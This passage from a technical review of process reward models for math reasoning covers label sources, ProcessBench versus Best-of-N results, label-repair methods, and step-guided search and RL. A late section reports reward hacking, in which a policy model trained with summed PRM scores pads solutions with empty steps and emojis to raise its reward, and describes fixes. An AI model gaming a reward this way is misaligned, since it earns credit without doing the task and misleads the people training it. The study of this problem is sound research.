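The team also varied the number of successes that a step needs to count as correct. Results on the unfiltered 3 million solutions got steadily worse as this threshold rose, so the best rule was the most lenient one, which calls a step wrong only if all eight completions fail. The two invented steps from the noise calculation show the trade-off:

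| A step counts as correct with | Chance that the wrong step passes | Chance that the correct step fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 8 | 83% | 43% |
| At least 2 successes in 8 | 50% | 81% |

A stricter rule catches more wrong steps but also rejects more correct ones. Correct steps are much more common in the training data, especially since the team dropped every step after the first error, so the extra correct steps rejected can easily outnumber the extra wrong steps caught.

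One successful completion out of eight is weak evidence that a step is correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies PRMs for problems with images, finds that positive labels based on very few successes act like reversed labels and harm training. The few successful completions often reached the right answer by correcting the step later. This finding is compatible with the Qwen result, because Zhang and colleagues tested only what happens when such steps count as wrong. A third option is to leave these steps out of the training data.

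### The released models

The team based its final training method on these experiments. It labelled its large dataset with eight completions per step and the lenient rule, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every solution, and kept the solutions on which the two methods agreed. It then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on the hard labels with cross-entropy loss, producing Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

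| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's PRM800K baseline | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (the judge) | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The 7B model outscored GPT-4o, all the open critics, and every other PRM the team tested except the 72B model. When Qwen announced the two models, it acknowledged that they still trailed o1-mini. On OlympiadBench, the 7B model approved 85.5% of correct solutions, up from 28.0% for the failed attempt, and located 55.7% of the errors, up from 13.2%. The 72B model located 67.9% of the errors but approved slightly fewer correct solutions, 82.0%.

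The 7B model also beat its judge by 12 points, although the judge has ten times as many parameters and its score in the table is a majority vote over eight critiques. *SCAN* describes training on a judge's labels as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Imitation alone would not normally make the small model so much better than the large one, so the completions probably helped by removing many of the judge's mistakes.

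It is hard to tell how much they contributed. A model trained on the filtered version of the 860,000 solutions scored about the same as the judge-trained model's 46.5. The final model used the same filter and scored 27 points more, but its dataset was more than four times as large and its solutions came from a wider mix of models. Zhang and colleagues do not separate these effects, and they report no model trained on the judge's labels alone at the larger scale.

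### How general the lessons are

In these experiments, Qwen models wrote the solutions, completed them, judged them and served as the base for the PRMs. They also wrote most of the solutions in ProcessBench, so a PRM trained on Qwen solutions may have an advantage on it over one trained on PRM800K, whose solutions came from an OpenAI model.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B led Skywork's 7B model by 31.4 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.4 on PRMBench, where most of the solutions come from PRM800K. The different mix of solutions is one possible reason for the smaller lead. Two other possible reasons are that PRMScore varies less between models than the ProcessBench F1 does and that PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors.

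The base model also affects the score. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 60.6 on ProcessBench and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 46.9 after both were trained on PRM800K in the same way. This 13.7-point gap is larger than the ten-point gap between human labels and the judge's labels in the Qwen team's comparison, so the exact scores in that comparison may not carry over to other base models, even if the ranking of label sources does.

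The same experiment complicates the advice to use hard labels. Qwen's PRM800K baseline merges the dataset's middle grade with its correct steps. Keeping that grade separate and training the model to predict all three grades raised the score from 56.5 to 60.6. Graded labels can evidently help when a person has graded the step. However, the share of correct OlympiadBench solutions that the model approved fell from 87.3% to 56.0%.

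PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, is smaller than the Qwen datasets and covers fewer problems. That should have put it at a disadvantage, so its lead over unfiltered automatic labels is convincing. But the final recipe's 17-point lead over PRM800K does not show that filtered labels are better than human ones sample for sample, because the recipe used far more data. Zhang and colleagues never trained a model on both kinds of label together. They list this among the limitations of their work and suggest growing a dataset gradually from the existing human labels.

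### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

Later researchers have generally accepted the ranking. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) repeats that automatic step labels can be worse than human labels and a judge's verdicts, and that consensus filtering helps. Results from several groups suggest that Monte Carlo labels can be repaired without a strong judge.

Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weak critic on ProcessBench, as a judge, but gave it an easier task than checking the mathematics. The judge read each successful completion, and if the completion explicitly corrected the step being labelled, it no longer counted as a success. This filtering addresses wrong steps that pass. To deal with correct steps that fail, the researchers trained a PRM on the corrected labels, replaced each label that differed strongly from the PRM's score with that score,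 and trained again. They repeated this three times, tolerating a smaller difference each time.

With the same 128,000 solutions and base model, the ProcessBench average rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining. (The accuracies in the same table imply about 47 for the middle score.) In one of the team's examples, the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly divides down to 481, but then treats 481 as prime and gets 484. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the correct answer is 40. On a scale of 0 to 100, the PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave the faulty step 88.9, and the final PRM gave it 35.8.

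*SCAN* estimates how reliable a completer's labels are from how often the completer solves the whole problem, without using a judge. It adds solutions with right answers to the training data only if the completer usually solves the problem. In solutions with wrong answers, it gives soft labels to the two steps before the apparent error, because the true error is often slightly earlier. Each soft label is the completer's success rate from that step divided by its success rate on the whole problem, with a maximum of 1. If the completer solves a problem half the time and succeeds from a step 40% of the time, the step gets a label of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

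A PRM trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5B model averaged 56.8 on ProcessBench. One trained on 197,000 samples from three models averaged 59.1, slightly above the PRM800K baseline. Its advantage came from the easier sets. On OlympiadBench it scored 45.9, against the baseline's 50.7, and approved fewer than half of the correct solutions. Cleaning the labels had reduced the old bias on hard problems but not removed it.

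Random variation in the counts is a separate problem, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, address only that. Their data record how many of 16 completions succeeded from each step. An ordinary PRM learns to predict the fraction. Theirs, called BetaPRM, predicts a probability distribution over the true success rate, described by a mean μ and a concentration κ, and training rewards it for making the observed count likely. The standard deviation of the distribution is

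σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

Two steps can therefore have the same score but differ in reliability. When μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.20 if κ is 3 and 0.06 if κ is 39.

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of PRM on the same data, which consist of problems with images, for each of four base models. BetaPRM was better in Best-of-16 by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, partly because its selection rule penalises solutions with many uncertain steps. The difference in finding faulty steps ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points. This fits the Qwen team's diagnosis, because treating the counts more carefully improves the forecast of success without turning it into a judgement of the step.

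### Labels without completions

Monte Carlo labelling is also expensive, and other methods avoid the completions. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how a step changes the probability that a language model gives to the right answer A, compared with M plausible wrong answers Ã:

r = [ log p(A | with step) − log p(A | without step) ] − (1/M) Σ [ log p(Ã | with step) − log p(Ã | without step) ]

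If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, r is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. The researchers use four wrong answers and average over four wordings of the prompt. In a separate test, leaving the wrong answers out of the formula reduced the F1 score from 39.5 to 15.5.

Lee and colleagues labelled the same 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions in several ways and trained a 4B model on each set. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels with eight completions averaged 27.7 on ProcessBench. The model trained on the new labels averaged 34.6, and those labels took 16% of the time to produce. A hybrid with a Monte Carlo label for the first step reached 36.8. Replacing the new labels in the hybrid with random numbers lowered the score to 18.7, so the improvement did not come from the Monte Carlo label.

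All these scores are low compared with the Qwen models', and the dataset was small. The method also still has the weakness Zhang and colleagues identified. It rewards progress towards the answer, so a correct step that doesn't make the answer more likely gets a score near zero.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does without even an answer key. To score a possible first error, the method puts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the step with the error. A language model assigns a probability to each sign, and the product of these probabilities measures how plausible that position is. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model's probabilities for a plus sign after them are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. A first error at step 2 then scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, higher than a first error at step 1 (0.10) or step 3 (0.11), or no error (0.16).

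The developers scored many solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones, and trained a PRM to choose the positions with the highest joint score. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the PRM800K solutions without the human labels. As a control, the same model scored each solution separately with the same formula. The trained PRM beat the control on all four ProcessBench sets, by 8.5 points on GSM8K and about 13 on each olympiad set. It averaged 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the control.

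They also trained a PRM on the human labels for the same solutions. In Best-of-8, it scored 60.0 and the unsupervised PRM scored 60.1. This is weak evidence about the labels, because all ten PRMs in the test scored between 60.0 and 60.8. The developers accept that the unsupervised PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors, but argue that it is competitive in the settings where people would use it.

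The labels in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* come from puzzles, such as stacking blocks or pushing boxes through a maze, in which a program can check every move. A move gets 0 if the rules forbid it, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the solver will have to backtrack, 0.75 if it is valid but not part of a best plan, and 1 if it is part of a best plan. The developers translated about a million such moves into sentences and added them to existing training data.

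| Training data | ProcessBench without planning data | With planning data |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's data | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The benefit shrinks as the original labels improve, which suggests that the exact labels mainly compensate for noise in the original ones. But the planning data also made each training set larger, and the developers did not add an equal amount of other data as a control. For the Qwen model, they continued training the finished PRM instead of starting again.

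The most recent result raises the question of whether good PRMs need step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4B model writes out its reasoning about a solution, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that last prediction. With 3,200 solutions, the model reached 85.2 on ProcessBench, almost seven points above Qwen's 72B PRM. However, it writes a critique, whereas the Qwen models score all the steps in one pass, and it started from a newer model that had already learned to reason at length. Its training signal also counts a solution with faulty steps as correct if the final answer is right, a known flaw that *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) discusses for another method based on final answers.

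## Why picking right answers does not show that a model checks steps

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen also ran a Best-of-8 test in their comparison of training labels, and it ranked their three main models in the opposite order from ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and each PRM picked the solution with the highest product of step scores. The table gives each PRM's average percentage of right answers and its ProcessBench score.

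| Method | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, Monte Carlo labels (Qwen's data) | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| PRM, language-model judge's labels | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| PRM, Monte Carlo labels (Math-Shepherd's data) | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Majority voting | 66.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9 | 38.9 |

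In the first three rows, the models that are better at finding errors pick fewer right answers. The first four PRMs all do worse than majority voting.

The Monte Carlo model beats the human-label model by only one point at Best-of-8, and about two-thirds of that gap comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math, where they scored 41.9 and 37.1. In the team's failed first attempt, switching from hard to soft labels lowered Best-of-8 by a similar amount, from 65.5 to 64.4, while ProcessBench stayed at 40.2. The one-point gap is therefore weak evidence that models that are better at finding errors pick worse answers. It is stronger evidence that Best-of-8 scores can fail to reflect a large difference in the ability to find errors, since the human-label model leads by 16 points on ProcessBench.

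The ORM is a clearer example of this. To test it on ProcessBench, the team cut each solution off after every step and had the ORM score each partial solution separately. Its ProcessBench score was about half that of Qwen's 72B PRM, but it was almost as good at picking right answers.

### How a faulty solution earns full credit

Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer even if a step is wrong. Suppose two of eight solutions reach the right answer, both through a faulty step, and the other six have wrong answers. A perfect step checker would mark down all eight, so its scores would not favor the two with the right answer. A model that misses the faulty steps might pick one of those two and get full credit.

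Zhang and colleagues argue that a good PRM can do worse on Best-of-N. This should happen only when every candidate contains a faulty step, because a solution without one also has the right answer. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with right answers contain a faulty step. If three of eight candidates had the right answer and their errors were independent, all three would contain a faulty step about one time in eight. The real figure is probably higher, since one model writes all the candidates and may repeat the same mistake. On easy problems, the effect should be small.

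Weak PRMs benefit from the same rule. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM found the error. Their averages weight the four problem sets equally, so the seven GSM8K cases count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The last column pools all 521 cases, using their figures for each set.

| PRM | Average of the four sets (%) | All 521 cases (%) |
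|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, Deepseek-Data | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| Skywork, 7B | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Every earlier model averaged under 40%. The best of them, the PRM800K baseline, found half of the errors in MATH but only about 30% of those in the olympiad sets. Pooling the cases gives the olympiad sets more weight, which widens the two Qwen releases' lead over the baseline.

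On MATH, Skywork's 7B model and the PRM800K baseline find nearly the same share of errors in solutions with wrong answers, 47.0% and 47.6%. In the 94 faulty solutions with right answers, the baseline finds 50.0% and Skywork's model only 26.6%. The right answer cannot have influenced the score of an earlier step, because each score depends only on the text up to that step. A more likely explanation is that Skywork's model partly predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer, as a value model does. A value model would give a fairly high score to an error that a solver could get past, and the errors in these 94 solutions were of that kind.

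Sampling more solutions does not remove the problem. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions to 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the ORM in the first table, had picked these solutions from up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the shares of right answers and sound solutions both generally rose, but the gap between them persisted.

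By final answers alone, Best-of-N scored far below pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has the right answer. The gap was smaller when only solutions found sound in the hand checks counted, so part of the apparent room for improvement consisted of flawed solutions with right answers. Because an ORM picked the solutions, these results do not show whether a good PRM would have picked sound ones more often.

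### From judging steps to judging answers

Zhang and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd, Skywork's 7B model and both EurusPRM models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the position were random, this would happen in about 12.5% of solutions with eight steps. The share was much lower for the two Qwen releases. The lowest score largely determines both the minimum and the product of the step scores, and the final step usually contains the answer. The first four PRMs therefore choose among solutions much as an ORM would.

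The Qwen team attributes this shift to developers optimising their models for Best-of-N. However, Monte Carlo labels could produce the same pattern without that tuning. In a solution with a wrong answer, the final step always gets a label of 0, because no later step can correct it. Earlier steps often get higher labels, because some completions from those steps still reach the right answer. A model that learned these labels well would tend to give a wrong solution its lowest score at the final step. The team did not train otherwise identical models with and without tuning for Best-of-N, so its results cannot separate the two causes.

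Labels from a language-model judge can also depend on the final answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that a judge with access to the reference answer marked flawed steps correct when the final answer was right, and sound steps incorrect when it was wrong. It instead took a separate vote on each step without the reference answer. PRMs trained on the voted labels scored modestly higher on ProcessBench, with 67.5 versus 66.4 for an ordinary PRM and 65.7 versus 63.2 for one that writes out its reasoning.

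A test on complete solutions can also fail to show whether a model's earlier scores are informative. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports on reward models trained on pairs of responses to general prompts. An ordinary model based on Llama 3.1 8B identified the preferred response 92.6% of the time from its final scores, but only 51.1% of the time, close to chance, from its scores halfway through. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training loss that pull each score towards the next one and towards the final one. Accuracy at the end was almost unchanged at 92.5%, while accuracy halfway through rose to 84.7%. Best-of-N selection by final score would hardly distinguish the two models.

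Nikulkov notes that even the improved scores reflect the expected final outcome rather than the quality of the text so far. A version trained on mathematics solutions with only final-answer labels scored 44.9 on ProcessBench.

### Choosing a rule for combining step scores

Multiplying the step scores or taking their minimum suits PRMs whose scores give the probability that each step is correct. A value model's score is instead a forecast for the whole solution. Multiplying several of these forecasts counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, and taking the minimum can use an early forecast that later steps have made obsolete. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

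Suppose a value model gives these invented scores to two solutions to a hard problem:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Solution A starts in a way that seldom succeeds but then solves the hard part. The model's score at the last step is much higher for A than for B, but the product and the minimum of the step scores are both higher for B.

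The team's Best-of-8 results support this advice only in part:

| PRM | Source of labels | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow, Deepseek-Data | Monte Carlo | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen's model trained on Math-Shepherd's data | Monte Carlo | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | Not stated | 64.8 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
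| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge | 69.3 | 69.2 | 68.5 |

The last score is the worst choice for the three models trained on human or filtered labels, as the argument predicts. It is the best choice for only one of the three models known to use plain Monte Carlo labels. When Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote the solutions, the last score was not the best choice for any of those three Monte Carlo models. The rule also affects the reversal in the first table. With the minimum instead of the product, the human-label model scores 65.6, 0.3 points below the Monte Carlo model's 65.9.

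*StrictPRMBench* (2026) separates how a system scores steps from how it combines the scores, and tests what happens when a solution loses a necessary step. If a solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, deleting one without changing the other scores raises the product from 0.60 to 0.63, so the incomplete solution looks better. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) stays at 0.95. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, deleting a step changed the selected solution more often with the product than with the geometric mean.

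Developers have not settled on one rule. *SCAN* uses the minimum for its own PRM. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product when it tests SCAN and Math-Shepherd, but the minimum for several PRMs that give other kinds of score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the last score and reports that its model slightly outperforms Qwen's PRM on MATH500, averaged over 8 to 128 candidates. That comparison may understate the performance of Qwen's PRM, because the last score was the worst of the three rules for that PRM in the Qwen team's tests.

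The selection method also affects critic models' scores. QwQ-32B-Preview picked a right answer 65.3% of the time when it graded every step and the solution with the highest share of steps marked correct won. It reached 67.6%, the same as Qwen's 7B PRM, when it compared the eight solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament. A Best-of-N score therefore measures the whole selection method, and the model's ability to judge steps is only one part of that.

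### How closely the two kinds of test agree

Song and colleagues compared PRMBench scores (PRMScore) with Best-of-8 results on solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview. Across seven PRMs, the standard deviation was 6.40 for PRMScore and 0.81 for the Best-of-8 average on MATH and OlympiadBench. PRMBench separates these models much more clearly, though a wide spread does not by itself make a test accurate. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven but the second-highest Best-of-8 average, ahead of Qwen's 7B PRM.

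To compare the two rankings, Song and colleagues used a statistic called Somers' D. It takes every pair of models and checks whether the one with the higher PRMScore also does better at Best-of-8:

D = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / number of pairs

Pairs with equal PRMScores do not count. D is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Seven models make 21 pairs. The two rankings put ten pairs in the same order and eleven in the opposite order, so D was −1/21, or about −0.05.

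Seven models are too few to establish much. If the two rankings were unrelated, D would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the result is compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one in either direction. D is +0.28 in the paper's fuller results, which cover 13 PRMs on four benchmarks, and −0.15 in a similar test of 13 language models as judges. Neither value is far enough from zero to show whether the rankings are related.

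The majority-voting baseline for the Best-of-8 results in this test is also oddly low. On a sample of 800 problems, MetaMath-7B picked right answers 80.9% of the time, eight points more than majority voting, even though it could not tell correct steps from faulty ones on PRMBench. A model that picks almost at random should not normally beat voting by so much. Unfinished solutions or answers that the scoring script failed to match could explain the low baseline, but the paper does not discuss it.

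In the Qwen team's own figures, ProcessBench and Best-of-8 scores are more closely related than readers might expect from its argument. The figures cover 11 PRMs, or 55 pairs. The two tests rank 38 pairs the same way and 13 the opposite way, and four pairs tie at Best-of-8, so D is 0.45. D falls to 0.17 without the two Qwen releases, which lead on both tests. A large improvement in finding errors may therefore help a PRM pick right answers, but smaller improvements do not reliably do so.

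*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a stronger link outside mathematics, among models that judge the work of agents using software tools. Accuracy on individual steps correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on the final outcome. Step judgements also improved Best-of-8 on GAIA, a set of questions that require such tools. However, some models with about the same outcome accuracy differed widely in step accuracy, so measuring outcome accuracy could not replace testing the steps.

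### When users only want the right answer

Someone who needs the answer to a calculation may not care how a model reached it. For that user, Best-of-N measures the right thing, and a PRM that rejects a lucky but correct solution has made a mistake. ORMs are also cheaper to train because they need no step labels. The Qwen team's larger test, with 64 solutions per problem on six benchmarks, gives this view its best support:

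| Method | Best-of-64 average (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 60.5 |

The ORM beat the PRM of the same size. The 7B PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench but did not beat majority voting. Results were similar at Best-of-8 when Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote the solutions. The ORM reached 70.8%, the 72B PRM 70.7%, majority voting 70.2% and the 7B PRM 69.9%.

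The ORM's lead at Best-of-64 depends on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where it got 11 right and the 72B PRM got 7. Without that benchmark, the PRM leads by 66.3% to 65.3%. The 7B PRM lost to voting mainly because it scored ten points lower on another small competition set, AMC 2023. The two 72B models are best regarded as tied, but the ORM is still the better choice for picking answers because its training data cost less.

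Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* by training ORMs and PRMs from the same base models. In mathematics, with PRM800K as training data, PRMs picked more right answers than ORMs when both only gave scores. When both wrote an analysis before their verdict, the ORMs were slightly ahead. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the ORMs and PRMs that only gave scores did about equally well, and the ORMs that wrote an analysis did best overall. A language model produced the step labels for these subjects, so noisy labels may account for some of the PRMs' weakness.

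Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs are at a disadvantage on long solutions, because every additional step is one more they can misjudge. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors in step scores, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's overall score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an ORM, the error has a limit that does not depend on length. In their tests, PRMs that wrote an analysis gained less over majority voting in subjects with longer solutions, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was −0.06 for PRMs that only gave scores, the kind that Qwen and Skywork released, so these tests hardly support the argument for that kind.

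ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step, and the two sides treat them in opposite ways. Lee and colleagues asked their models to predict whether the final answer was right, and the PRMs did especially badly on these solutions. Lee and colleagues describe them as recoveries from earlier mistakes, which a PRM wrongly rejects. Zhang and colleagues count it as a success when a PRM finds the faulty step. Some of the solutions may be real recoveries, but others reach the right answer without correcting the error, and the ProcessBench labels do not separate the two.

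However, the ORMs became much less accurate when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps in these solutions with steps from other solutions, so they must have been using the steps to predict the answer. This may also be why Qwen's ORM outscored several PRMs on ProcessBench.

A model that chooses among proofs cannot succeed by recognising the right answer, because the user wants the argument itself. Even then, a large gain on a checking benchmark can accompany only a small advantage over choosing at random. Training on *LeanPRM*'s data raised a 4B model's accuracy on the project's own proof-checking benchmark from 48.2% to 74.7%. *LeanPRM* reports that when the model chose among 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

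## Using step scores to guide search and train reasoning models

Best-of-N uses a PRM only after the policy model has finished its solutions, but a PRM can also score each step as soon as the policy model writes it. Developers can use these scores to steer a solution in progress or to reward the policy model during training.

### Choosing one step at a time

In greedy search, the policy model writes several versions of the first step, the PRM scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. This repeats for each later step until the solution reaches an answer. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tried this with eight candidates per step on the seven benchmarks from their Best-of-8 test. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy model because its outputs are more varied.

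| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 57.4 |
| Greedy search, Skywork 7B | 62.2 |
| Majority voting over 8 solutions | 62.5 |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.5 |
| Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 66.5 |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66.6 |
| At least one of 8 solutions is right | 72.8 |

The 72B PRM guided every step but did no better than an ORM that scored only finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results are close because both methods generate about the same amount of text. The 7B PRM's one-point lead over majority voting comes entirely from the MMLU STEM benchmark. The team did not report Best-of-8 results for the PRMs with this policy model, so it is unclear whether searching step by step is better than scoring finished solutions with the same PRM.

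A correct step is also not always useful. To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, one candidate step might factor the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) and another might multiply both sides by 7. Both are correct, so a PRM that judges only correctness should score both close to 1, and a tiny difference in score could determine which one the search keeps. Greedy search never returns to a candidate it has dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest search methods that can backtrack. They also point out that value models suit search better than PRMs, because value models predict whether a step will lead to the right answer.

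Monte Carlo labels, which made Qwen's early models poor at finding errors, might therefore be useful for search, but the Qwen team did not test those models for it. Skywork's 7B model, which seems to behave partly like a value model, did worse than Qwen's 7B PRM, but a single model with undisclosed training data is weak evidence.

DeepSeek tried a more elaborate method, Monte Carlo tree search, while developing its reasoning model R1. The method explores many partial solutions and returns to the promising ones, guided by a value model. The team trained both the policy model and the value model on the solutions it found, then repeated the process. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this worked poorly at scale for two reasons. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so the team had to limit the branches, and the search could get stuck on a mediocre solution. A value model that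 scores small steps is also hard to train, which kept the process from improving itself. Search with an already trained value model could still improve answers.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes solutions, and training makes its choices more or less likely depending on the rewards that follow. If the only reward is for the final answer, every step in a solution shares the same credit or blame. Step scores could direct the credit to the steps that deserve it. The standard method gives step t the sum of all rewards from that step to the end, called its return:

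G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−t) r_n

Here r is the reward for a step, n is the number of steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards. Training then subtracts a baseline, such as the average return of other solutions to the same problem. A step becomes more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

When a reward adds up step scores, it grows with the number of steps. Suppose a right answer earns 5 points and each step also earns its PRM score. A correct solution with four steps that score 0.9 each gets 8.6 points. A wrong solution gets 9.0 if it has ten harmless steps, such as "Let us read the problem again", that also score 0.9 each. A model trained on these rewards can gain more from padding than from solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better.

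Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in practice in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using the same weights as in the example and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
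| Answer check only | 30.6 |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.6 |
| Answer check and PRM, after the first of five passes through the data | 11.2 |
| Answer check and PRM with both fixes described below | 31.4 |

The ORM made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the answer check already establishes. The PRM made the model much worse. In one example, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model's first steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scores at 0.96 or higher although they contain no mathematics. Later steps are just a single word or an emoji and still score above 0.1. The total return is 146.42, which would take well over a hundred steps to reach.

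Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a harmless step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and a faulty one that scores 0.3 gets −0.5. The second fix, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets only the reward for the answer. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, their step rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. From any step before the last, the remaining step rewards, including its own, add up to that step's score, so extra steps later in the solution cannot raise that step's return.

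The fixes stopped the collapse, but together they beat the answer check alone by less than one point. A simpler penalty for each additional step could still favour repetition in tests on artificial solutions. Gao and colleagues also trained five other Qwen models with both fixes. The strongest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, improved only from 83.3% to 83.4% on MATH. Its accuracy with random sampling rose by 28 points, but the original model often produced strange characters when sampled, so much of this gain may have come from cleaner output.

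### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 after training its reasoning with rewards based on simple rules. For mathematics, a program checked the format and compared the final answer with the known one. R1-Zero, a version trained only by reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 without any reward for individual steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, small steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates training. The team found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and helpful in search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation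 in large-scale reinforcement learning.

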